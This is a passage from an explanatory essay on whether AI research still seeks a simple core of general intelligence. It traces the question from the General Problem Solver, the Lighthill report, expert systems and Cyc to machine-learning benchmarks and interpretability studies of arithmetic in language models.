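# The search for a core of general intelligence in AI: still pursued or abandoned?

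## What a kernel of intelligence is, and how to tell whether a search for it is alive

A kernel, or core, of intelligence is a small set of principles or mechanisms from which general intelligence would follow. General intelligence is the ability to learn or solve a very wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Since the 1950s, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have expected to find such a kernel, much as physicists found a few laws behind many kinds of motion. Others think an intelligent mind is a large collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so building one means assembling that collection.

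Mainstream AI, the work that dominates the large conferences, university departments and leading companies, largely gave up the search. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide last updated in February 2026, dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when the field moved from general-purpose systems to particular domains and special-purpose solutions. A smaller group outside the mainstream kept looking. Around 40 people came to its 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks), and it had its own conference by 2008 and journal by 2009. The search has since returned to the mainstream in changed forms, usually relying on one general way of learning. By around 2020, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, many in AI had accepted computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson",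 which favours simple general-purpose methods.

### Four meanings of "kernel"

"Kernel" is an informal label, and people who use it may be looking for quite different things.

Some want a mathematical formula for ideal intelligence, one that defines what the best possible agent would do in any environment. AIXI is the best-known example. Such a formula can be very short and still be useless as a design. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) point out in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that an algorithm able to learn to predict any data source as well as any computable predictor could fits easily into 100 lines of Python, but such an algorithm needs infinite computing power.

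Others want a short learning procedure that starts with next to nothing and acquires the rest from experience. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence this way, as the domain-independent skills that give a system "the ability to learn anything". In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how short a learning procedure can be by releasing a 200-line Python program that trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type. The file contains the training documents, the code that cuts text into units, the neural network, and the loops that train and run it. "Everything else is just efficiency," wrote Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, but "everything else" includes the enormous amounts of text and computation needed to produce a capable model.

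A kernel might also be a mechanism inside a finished mind that does the same work whether its owner is solving an equation or planning a journey. Finding it would require examining the inside of a brain or a trained network. Psychologists have a statistical candidate, the general factor or *g*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different tests. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, objects that *g* describes a correlation among human abilities and does not make humans able in every domain.

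Finding one of these does not necessarily mean finding the others, and arithmetic in large language models is a good example. These models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the learning procedure is short and uniform. If simple procedures produced simple minds, we might expect to find something inside the network like the column subtraction that children learn at school.

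In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four models that they had not trained specially for it. To find the components that mattered, they gave a model a sum, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the middle and later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to get the sums right. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to crude rules. Given "226 – 68", for instance, one neuron becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to the size of one operand, to a remainder or to a pattern of digits. The model answers 158 because many neurons each raise that number's score a little, though none of them computes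 it. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", neither an algorithm nor a memorised table. For each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons served that operation alone.

In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and found one compact set of neurons at work in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the success into the failure repaired most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. This suggests that the formats share some machinery, although that machinery is still a bag of heuristics.

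Sums with answers under 1,000 are a very small part of intelligence, and Naganna and colleagues list rival accounts of how models do them, including one based on geometric representations of numbers. The arithmetic work therefore cannot rule out a simple mechanism elsewhere in a trained network, but it does show that a short learning procedure does not guarantee a simple mechanism in the network it produces.

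The near-synonyms differ in the same ways. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses "simple(ish) core of intelligence" to mean an undiscovered learning algorithm, which Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs. In *Identifying The Principles, Perhaps The Laws, Of Intelligence*, the AI historian McCorduck welcomed a 2015 paper by three scientists as the start of something like Newton's laws for the mind, which is closer to a defining theory. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* has an appendix on whether there is "a simple algorithm for intelligence". A sceptic writing on Scott Aaronson's blog expected no "wonder algorithm", only "better and better gadgets". These writers could all be right, because they are not all describing the same thing.

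### Compact and composite intelligence

In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* (2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous DragonGod tries to make the question more precise. DragonGod uses "compact" to mean mostly "non-composite". General intelligence is compact if some optimiser (a process that searches for good solutions) can handle real-world problems in general without being an assembly of many narrow optimisers. It need not handle every conceivable problem, but it must be efficient, since random search can also solve any finite problem given enough time. The opposing "ensemble" hypothesis is that no useful optimiser of this kind exists, and that general ability comes from selecting, generating and combining narrow ones.

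Compact does not mean short. DragonGod counts AIXI as composite despite its brief formula.

DragonGod leans towards the ensemble view, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Adults with damage to a particular region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still telling objects apart, and in a much rarer condition people can tell faces apart but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. A general-purpose recogniser ought not to specialise this way. DragonGod also cites evidence for the other side, which is that the visual cortex of people blind from birth handles other tasks, such as reading braille. DragonGod concludes that the general part of human intelligence is a procedure for making specialised circuits to fit each task.

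A commenter replied that this blurs the difference between an agent with a fixed stock of specialised processes, which can do little beyond them, and an agent that builds new ones whenever it needs them. DragonGod answered that the ensemble hypothesis had meant the second kind all along. That is a large concession, because a procedure for building specialised processes is itself a candidate for a kernel, in the sense of a short learning procedure. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly guessed in 2014 that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module". DragonGod still sees a practical difference. Improving a truly compact optimiser would make an agent more accurate in all the domains it already knows, while improving the building procedure would only make it quicker to learn new ones. Even so, it seems best to ask separately whether the learner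 is compact and whether what it becomes is compact.

Some evidence about brains also favours simple general principles over an ensemble, though Salamon and colleagues thought it did so only weakly. They contrasted the view of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first, with that of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who saw the mind as a "swiss army knife" of special-case solutions. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, but if every gain in intelligence took a new trick, more of the same tissue should add little. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, so it may be fairly easy to achieve.

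The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm beats any other. A learner does well only when its assumptions suit its environment. So if one kind of intelligence works for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity, and whether a kernel exists depends partly on the world. DragonGod takes the patchwork in the human brain as a sign that the world is not regular enough for a compact optimiser. A commenter disagreed with the reasoning, arguing that a landscape with a hundred tall, sharp peaks has plenty of structure to exploit, but that exploiting it still means dealing with each peak separately.

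The composite view has long had supporters among people who want to build AGI. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another. In philosophy, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends the view that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, rather than a unified capacity.

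### Research programmes, and three tests for a live one

A search for something hidden has no natural deadline, because its supporters can always respond to a failure by saying that the thing lies a little further on. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, developed a way to judge such efforts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains at length. He disagreed with Karl Popper's standard that scientists should reject a theory when its predictions fail, observing that good scientists often keep such theories. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's mechanics until Einstein had something better, even though they had known for decades that it did not fit Mercury's orbit.

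Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme is a sequence of theories that share a *hard core*, a few central claims that its members refuse to give up. The core predicts little by itself. Astronomers can't use Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be tonight without further assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies involved. Such assumptions make up the *protective belt*. When a prediction fails, members change the belt and keep the core. In the search for a single learning procedure, the hard core is the claim that the procedure exists, and the belt contains the current guesses about network design, data and computing power. If a system disappoints, its builders blame the design or the size of the computer and still hold that the procedure exists.

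This could excuse any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos added a condition. A programme is *progressive* if its successive theories predict surprising facts that neither earlier versions nor rival programmes predicted, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if it stops making new predictions or its predictions keep failing, so that its members are always explaining results after the event. Degenerating programmes sometimes become progressive again.

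Lakatos also described a failure that is harder for a programme's own researchers to notice. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how evidence partially confirms scientific theories, and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Researchers in Carnap's programme kept solving problems, which made it look productive, but increasingly these were problems the programme itself had created. Since the programme was mathematical philosophy and predicted no observations, Lakatos judged it by how far it had drifted from its original question. The same standard suits purely mathematical theories of intelligence.

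This suggests three tests for whether a research programme is alive. The first is that people and money must be committed to it, because a hard core that nobody defends is only of historical interest. This is the easiest test to pass, and funders can follow fashion.

Its members must also state the aim. This requirement guards against Carnap's kind of drift, and against attributing a search for a kernel to people who wanted something else. The Poggio Lab at MIT clearly meets it, having written on its blog that intelligence, natural or artificial, "must rest on fundamental principles", as physics does.

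The hardest test is whether the programme yields new results that its central assumption predicted. Suppose a laboratory believes that one learning procedure suffices for everything, and its system plays excellent chess after the team has spent a year adapting it to chess. People who think every domain needs its own tricks would have expected that too, so the high score doesn't favour the laboratory's view. But if the same procedure, unchanged, then masters a subject that nobody had in mind when they designed it, the result would be hard to explain on the separate-tricks view.

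A programme can pass two of these tests and fail the third. As Byrnes described it in 2025, the search for the cortex's learning algorithm had an explicit aim and decades of work and billions of dollars behind it, but it had produced dozens of theories that contradicted one another and only toy simulations. On that description, the search was alive but going badly.

### Giving up the goal, giving up the method, or waiting

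A field may stop publishing on a subject for at least three reasons. Researchers may have abandoned the goal, because they no longer believe in general intelligence or no longer want to build it. They may have abandoned only a method, because they still want machines that can do whatever people can but no longer expect to get there by finding a kernel. Or they may have postponed work on both until they have better tools or bigger computers.

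All three attitudes appear among the objections that Wang and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out to answer at the time of the 2006 workshop. Some critics said there was no such thing as general intelligence, which rejects the goal itself. Some said special-purpose systems work better, which rejects only the method, since a person who believes this can still hope to cover everything people do, one system at a time. Others said it was too early. The difference helps predict what people will do next, since someone who was only waiting will come back when conditions improve.

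The distinction matters most for deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers. According to *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the field has advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs and not by understanding intelligence better, and some people now wonder whether there are any general principles to understand. Laboratories that work this way still pursue general intelligence, but they have stopped looking for a theory of the finished mind before building it. They still depend on a kernel of another kind, a short procedure for producing such a mind, and rely on it more heavily than anyone before them.

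## The General Problem Solver and the turn to knowledge

The search for a core of intelligence is about as old as the field's name. In August 1955, four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction and self-improvement, and the researchers hoped to make a significant advance within the summer. They suspected that existing computers were too slow and had too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write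 programs that made full use of them.

The conjecture does not require a kernel. A precise description of intelligence might be short or very long, and a machine built from thousands of unrelated descriptions would satisfy the conjecture as well as one built on a single principle. But many people who joined the field in the next few years hoped the description would be short. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977), Goldstein and Papert recalled the early hope that "a few simple but very powerful techniques" would together be enough to make programs intelligent.

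### A general method for solving problems

The best-known of these attempts was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with the programmer Cliff Shaw and described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS was general because it kept the method separate from the task. A user described a problem in a standard form, giving the starting situation, the goal, the permitted moves (called operators) and the conditions each operator needed. The problem-solving part of the program stayed the same, whether the problem came from logic or a puzzle book.

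That part used *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and chooses an operator that reduces this kind of difference. If it can apply the operator, it does so and compares again. If some condition stands in the way, the program makes meeting that condition a subgoal and works on it in the same way, which can create further subgoals.

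The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three disks, small, medium and large, sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on top of a smaller one. Suppose the program ranks differences by disk size, with the largest disk the most important. The large disk is on A and belongs on C, so the program selects the operator "move the large disk to C". The other two disks are in the way, so it sets the subgoal of moving both to B. The more important difference is now the position of the medium disk. The small disk blocks it, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving the small disk to C.

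It can do that at once. It then returns to the goals it had put aside and moves the medium disk to B, the small disk on top of it, and the large disk to C, where it stays. The medium disk has to go to C next but has the small one on top, so the program moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C and the small disk to C. It has used seven moves, the fewest possible, and tried no wrong ones.

Much of the credit for this solution belongs to whoever ranked the differences, rather than to the general method. If GPS gave the small disk top priority, it would move that disk to C first and later have to take it off to make room for the large one. The user also had to specify which operators reduce which differences. Anyone can do this for three disks and three pegs, but nobody knew how to do it for medicine or everyday life.

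Without such guidance, a program has to search. If every step offers *b* choices, there are *b*^*d* possible paths of *d* steps. With ten choices per step, a problem that takes twenty steps has 10^20 paths, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need three years, but adding three steps to the problem would cancel the gain. Cutting the choices per step from ten to five helps far more, because it leaves about 10^14 paths, which the original computer could check in little more than a day. But working out which five choices to ignore generally requires knowledge of the subject.

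This growth in the number of possibilities is called the *combinatorial explosion*, and it is the main reason GPS never moved beyond puzzles to practical problems.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the disappointment affected public policy. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for work on fluid flow, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and in 1973 the council published his survey with four replies. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagreed more about whether AI was a distinct field than about what it had achieved.

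Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and the mind. In category B, the "bridge" between them, researchers built robots and programs that imitated human abilities in games, puzzles and table-top worlds of toy blocks. The search for general intelligence belonged to category B, and Lighthill thought it was failing.

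In all three categories, Lighthill found that programs worked when their builders had put in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, and that general programs disappointed. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like county club players in England, and Lighthill credited even that to the people who had put their own chess expertise into a formula for judging positions. The general-purpose program, the field's "coveted long-term goal", seemed "as remote as ever". Lighthill expected AI to split up within 25 years, with automation joining engineering and the brain models joining psychology and neurobiology. He doubted that anyone would build a general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

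Lighthill added a postscript about Terry Winograd's language program at MIT because it had impressed many people. The program could discuss imaginary blocks in ordinary English and rearrange them. Lighthill admired it but pointed out that it relied heavily on stored knowledge about blocks, and that a large computer could barely keep up a slow conversation about them. Extending the method to a much wider subject would lead to the combinatorial explosion.

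Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for "basic" and that its purpose was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whatever produced that behaviour. He found only one serious argument in Lighthill's survey, the combinatorial explosion, and said AI researchers had understood it for years. They dealt with it by using heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search. Lighthill had objected that the intelligence in a heuristic comes from the human who supplies it. Sutherland thought this beside the point, since working out how to express and use such knowledge was itself worth doing. But he agreed that researchers still faced the harder problem of finding general heuristics with which a program could develop specific ones for itself, and admitted that no solution was in sight.

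Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel, is the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight. He wanted an equivalent theory of intelligence, though it was still "at a primitive stage". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, saw that it mattered a great deal whether such a theory existed. He accepted that there was at least one general principle about heuristics, the Hart-Nilsson-Raphael theorem, but doubted that there were many more. The theorem sets out when a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance is sure to find the shortest route. Even so, it covers only how to use the estimates, which someone who knows the problem still has to supply.

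John McCarthy, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, gave the clearest defence of a general science of intelligence in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead without studying brains or building anything useful.

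McCarthy was just as frank about the failures. Researchers had occasionally devised schemes, such as GPS, that were meant to handle any problem once they had the relevant knowledge. The inventors of two such schemes had published incorrect predictions about what computers would soon do. McCarthy asked future inventors to be more guarded, but still thought that "most likely, one of them will eventually prove adequate". In Lakatos's terms, McCarthy kept the hard core while giving up part of the protective belt.

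The survey's effect on British AI was large, though historians disagree about how much of it was Lighthill's doing. An overview published with the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues blames the survey for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. The next major programme came out of a meeting in September 1982. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found in the archives that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent inquiry from the start, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council seems to have been worried about costs.

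Funding might have been limited anyway. Even Sutherland, who wanted to save basic AI, advised against spending a sum like £1 million on it at once, because Britain had too few first-class people and was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories.

### Knowledge in place of method

American researchers were also turning away from general methods, and Lighthill had little to do with it. In December 1971, more than a year before his survey appeared in print, Minsky and Papert (1971) explained in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that their laboratory at MIT now preferred toy blocks and children's stories to the traditional puzzles, games and theorem proving, because the newer subjects gave them a better way to study how a mind represents what it knows.

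In 1977 Goldstein and Papert described the change as a shift of paradigm. The older "power" strategy was to look for faster computers, better search or stronger logic, which would help equally with every subject, while the newer "knowledge" strategy was to look for better ways to store and use many particular kinds of knowledge. Goldstein and Papert said a decade of experience had shown that uniform search was hopelessly inefficient on complex problems.

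Goldstein and Papert illustrated the point with the sentences "John tickled the girl with the feather" and "John tickled the girl with the funny nose". The grammar is the same, yet even a five-year-old knows that John might have used the feather for tickling but not the nose, because the child knows what feathers and noses are for. No improvement in grammar or search can supply that knowledge. They also quoted an earlier suggestion by Minsky and Papert that very intelligent people may have better knowledge about how to organise what they know, rather than better general methods of thinking.

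*Expert systems*, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts, provided most of the practical evidence. Their leading advocate, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, and Douglas Lenat stated the lesson as a "Knowledge Principle" in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). The principle holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of what it specifically knows about that task, and that only a small part of this knowledge can be generalised across subjects without losing most of its power.

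Lenat and Feigenbaum's main example was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had begun in the 1960s with the biologist Joshua Lederberg and others. Dendral worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. Given the formula C20H43N, it had to find the right arrangement of 64 atoms. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many candidate structures remained as the program used more kinds of knowledge.

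| Knowledge used, added in order | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The first principles of chemistry removed only about a sixth of the candidates that remained at that stage, while a specialist's rules for reading one kind of instrument removed more than a million and left a single answer. These numbers depend on the order in which the principles and rules were applied, and they come from one problem that Dendral's builders chose to show. Still, it is easy to see why the builders lost interest in cleverer search when a specialist's rules could leave nothing to search.

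Other systems took the same approach. Mycin, a medical adviser, took each possible conclusion and worked backwards through every rule that might support it. R1, which the computer manufacturer DEC began using in 1981, worked forwards through its rules. Both methods are simple, but the systems performed well. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules could make a program competent at many useful jobs. They counted thousands of expert systems by 1987, in fields from geology to finance.

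Lenat and Feigenbaum had little sympathy for people hoping to discover a secret ingredient of thought, or "Maxwell's Equations of Thought". They thought almost all the power lay in the bulk of the knowledge, though they did not deny that a small reasoning mechanism exists. Their "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered control mechanism. In their view, researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and a standard program could apply them. There might well be a simple core, but finding it would bring little progress.

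### Cyc, an attempt to write common sense down

Expert systems were brittle, working well within their subject but failing absurdly just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. Connecting many expert systems did not help, because each relied on its own simplified model of the world. A factory scheduling system might lack the information that a milling machine with a hole in its base plate can still handle large parts, but not small ones that would fall through.

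A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on more general knowledge, or on an analogy with something quite different. Lenat therefore set out to give a computer the general knowledge that everyone has but hardly anyone writes down, such as that water flows downhill and that people live for one unbroken stretch of time. He started the project, called Cyc, in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented it as a solution to brittleness and to the large amount of labour each new system needed.

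People use a lot of this knowledge when they read. For example, anyone who understands "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened." can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither fact is stated. A programmer can supply the missing facts for any one text, but will have to add more for the next.

Lenat and Feigenbaum put the total at about a million "frames", or structured entries for concepts. They cited three rough estimates close to that figure. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another, from Minsky, assumed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to take about ten years and 200 person-years of labour, and to cost $50 million.

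They planned three stages over the next three decades. First, people would write a large body of knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than from hand-coding. Finally, when it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would do its own research. The plan assumed that the more one knows, the faster one learns, so hand-coding was only needed to get started.

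By 2017, when the three decades were up, Cyc contained about 1.5 million terms and more than 24 million facts and rules. People had written most of them by hand, which took well over 1,000 person-years, at least five times the original estimate. The system never took over its own learning in the way the plan required. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, sold software based on Cyc to businesses and government agencies, and Lenat led the project until his death in 2023.

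By Lakatos's standard, the main prediction from Cyc's central idea was bold, and it failed. The programme still continued for decades, with staff, customers and an explicit aim. The reason for the failure is less clear. Perhaps Cyc still had too little knowledge, or perhaps common sense does not fit well into sentences that people write one at a time.

### Minsky's "no trick"

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, was among those who concluded that there was no core. He spent much of the 1970s and 1980s on a theory called the Society of Mind, in which a mind consists of many small processes, or "agents", each too simple to be intelligent. A child stacking blocks might use separate agents for finding a block, grasping it, moving it and deciding when to stop, with other agents to coordinate them. In a passage quoted in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Minsky wrote that "the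 trick is that there is no trick" and that the power of intelligence comes from the diversity of the parts.

Minsky later supported this with anatomical evidence that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with markedly different structures, many of which take part in different mental activities. Everyday words like "intelligence" and "understanding" may therefore each refer to a complicated set of mechanisms rather than a single thing. Evolutionary psychologists have also listed behaviours found in every culture, including music, dance, and the use of pronouns and verbs, which some people take as a sign that evolution built many specialised abilities into the brain.

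Michael Nielsen, who wrote the textbook, accepts the evidence but not the conclusion. He points out that comets, planets and stars also behave very differently, yet one law of gravitation explains how they all move. The brain's regions might likewise differ because common principles produced different structures in different circumstances. He is right that many parts do not imply many principles, but this does not show that common principles exist. For that, Nielsen looks to other evidence, such as how little genetic information there is to specify a brain.

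Nielsen is less optimistic than the reply suggests, and doesn't expect to ever see a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. But Nielsen thinks researchers should act as though one exists, because optimists try more things.

### What the failure counted against

GPS tested one candidate for the core, a general search method that would solve problems given little more than a statement of them. That idea failed, and Sutherland and McCarthy, who rejected Lighthill's conclusions, did not defend it. But a short procedure that *acquires* knowledge is a different kind of core. A program that learned the knowledge Dendral's builders typed in would satisfy the Knowledge Principle as well as Dendral did.

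Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered this and had evidence against it. Lenat's program AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for exploring them. It produced hundreds of surprises and then stopped producing useful ideas. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in about half a dozen subjects and also stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of knowledge the two programs began with, and concluded that a system with little knowledge will learn little. They recognised that babies seem to be an exception, but answered that evolution has prepared the newborn brain well for learning. They left the details to later science.

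That leaves a large gap in the argument, because a brain that evolution has prepared for learning is one of the things people mean by a kernel. Goldstein and Papert left a similar gap. They held that a very young child already has the basic mental equipment and that later growth comes from acquiring knowledge, but they were more interested in the knowledge. AM and Eurisko were also a narrow test of learning, because they explored ideas they had generated themselves and did not have millions of books to learn from.

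Large language models have since made it possible to separate two claims that seemed to belong together in 1987, that competence depends on knowledge and that people must first write that knowledge down as rules. The models contain an enormous amount of knowledge, which fits the first claim, but they acquire it from text instead of handwritten rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's vain hopes.

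In the 1970s and 1980s, though, nobody had a learning procedure that could do this. Lighthill thought the general goal was out of reach for the rest of the century. Lenat kept the goal and tried to reach it by encoding knowledge by hand. Newell kept looking for a general mechanism. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, he created Soar, a problem-solving system that also learns from its own solutions and is still being developed. But expert systems had shown that a program could be useful without being general, and many more researchers worked on systems for single tasks. Shared benchmarks later reinforced this habit.

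## Machine learning's turn to narrow tasks and benchmarks

In machine learning, a program learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. This could reduce the kind of hand-coding that had overwhelmed Cyc, and between the late 1980s and the 2010s machine learning grew into the largest part of AI. But most of its researchers trained each program for a single task, such as recognising speech, reading handwritten digits or filtering spam.

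Machine learning researchers turned to narrow tasks partly out of embarrassment. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, funders lost patience, and "artificial intelligence" became an awkward phrase to put on a grant application. In a report on the future of AI research, the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), recalled that many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase before deep learning took off and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. According to the report, researchers across the field also learned not to speculate about the future. Researchers had also found a way to measure success that suited narrow tasks very well.

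### The common task method

The *common task method* took shape in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol, and American government support was patchy for years afterwards. When the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began paying for speech research again in the mid-1980s, programme manager Charles Wayne wanted evidence of progress that no one could fake. Under his plan, every laboratory would work on the same recordings, and a government standards bureau would score the results.

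The score was the *word error rate*, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show all the ships in the gulf" and the program writes "show all ships in the golf", it has left out one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is two out of seven, or 29%. An official could use this score to compare two laboratories without knowing anything about phonetics.

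The best-known later example is the ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition contest held every year from 2010 to 2017. Teams had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which were dog breeds. The organisers gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and a separate set of test photographs, 100,000 of them in 2012, whose labels they kept secret. Each team submitted five guesses per test photograph, and the answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The organisers then published a ranking of the teams by error rate.

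This procedure prevents several ways researchers could mislead themselves or others. When everyone has the same training data, a better score suggests a better method rather than a larger collection of photographs. Memorising the training photographs does not help with test photographs whose labels are secret. Because the organisers choose the measure in advance, a team cannot pick whichever one makes it look best. The public ranking also shows the losing teams which methods to copy.

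In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best team. The result persuaded people who had not been convinced by years of argument, and within two years nearly every serious entrant was using deep networks. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%.

Each score a team receives reveals a little about the test set's hidden labels, so a team that submits hundreds of slightly different versions of its model can keep whichever scored best by luck. The ImageNet organisers therefore allowed only two submissions a week. In 2015 they found that a group at the Chinese company Baidu had used several accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months, and they barred the group for a year.

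A more basic limitation for anyone looking for a core of intelligence is that benchmark scores don't measure how general a method is. A team that spends a year designing detectors for dogs' ears gets as much credit for each point as a team whose learning procedure would work just as well on sound or text. The Toronto network belonged to a family of methods that turned out to work on sound and text, but its ImageNet score didn't reflect that.

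### Funders, reviewers and careers

Benchmarks suited nearly everyone who made decisions about research. Funders could set a target, check progress every year and stop paying if the scores stopped improving. Companies could set targets too, by offering prizes. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, and paid the prize in 2009.

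Reviewers also favoured this kind of work. According to *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012), the leading conferences and journals required a "machine learning contribution", which reviewers often took to mean a new algorithm or theoretical analysis. Finding a problem worth solving, collecting the data and persuading anyone to use the result did not count. Reviewers did not ask which kinds of example a program got wrong, or why authors had chosen their data sets.

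A doctoral student who has four or five years to publish several papers has good reason to work on benchmarks. Improving a score on public data may take a few months and gives reviewers a result they can judge quickly, while a system meant to learn anything might take a decade and produce no score along the way. Success on benchmarks then attracts more work on benchmarks. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes this as a feedback loop, in which a field that prizes performance steers later researchers towards it and away from other aims.

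### What researchers worked on

Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, checked how common these habits were in 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 148 that reported experiments, 57 used artificial data and 55 used data from the UCI archive, a public collection of standard data sets at the University of California, Irvine. Thirty-four used no data from outside these two sources. Only one paper explained what its results meant for the field the data came from.

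Two of the archive's most popular data sets describe irises and mushrooms. Wagstaff wrote that many researchers had competed to classify them, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The scores were also hard to interpret without knowing how the classifications would be used. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for sorting irises, but someone planning to eat the mushrooms would want at least 99%.

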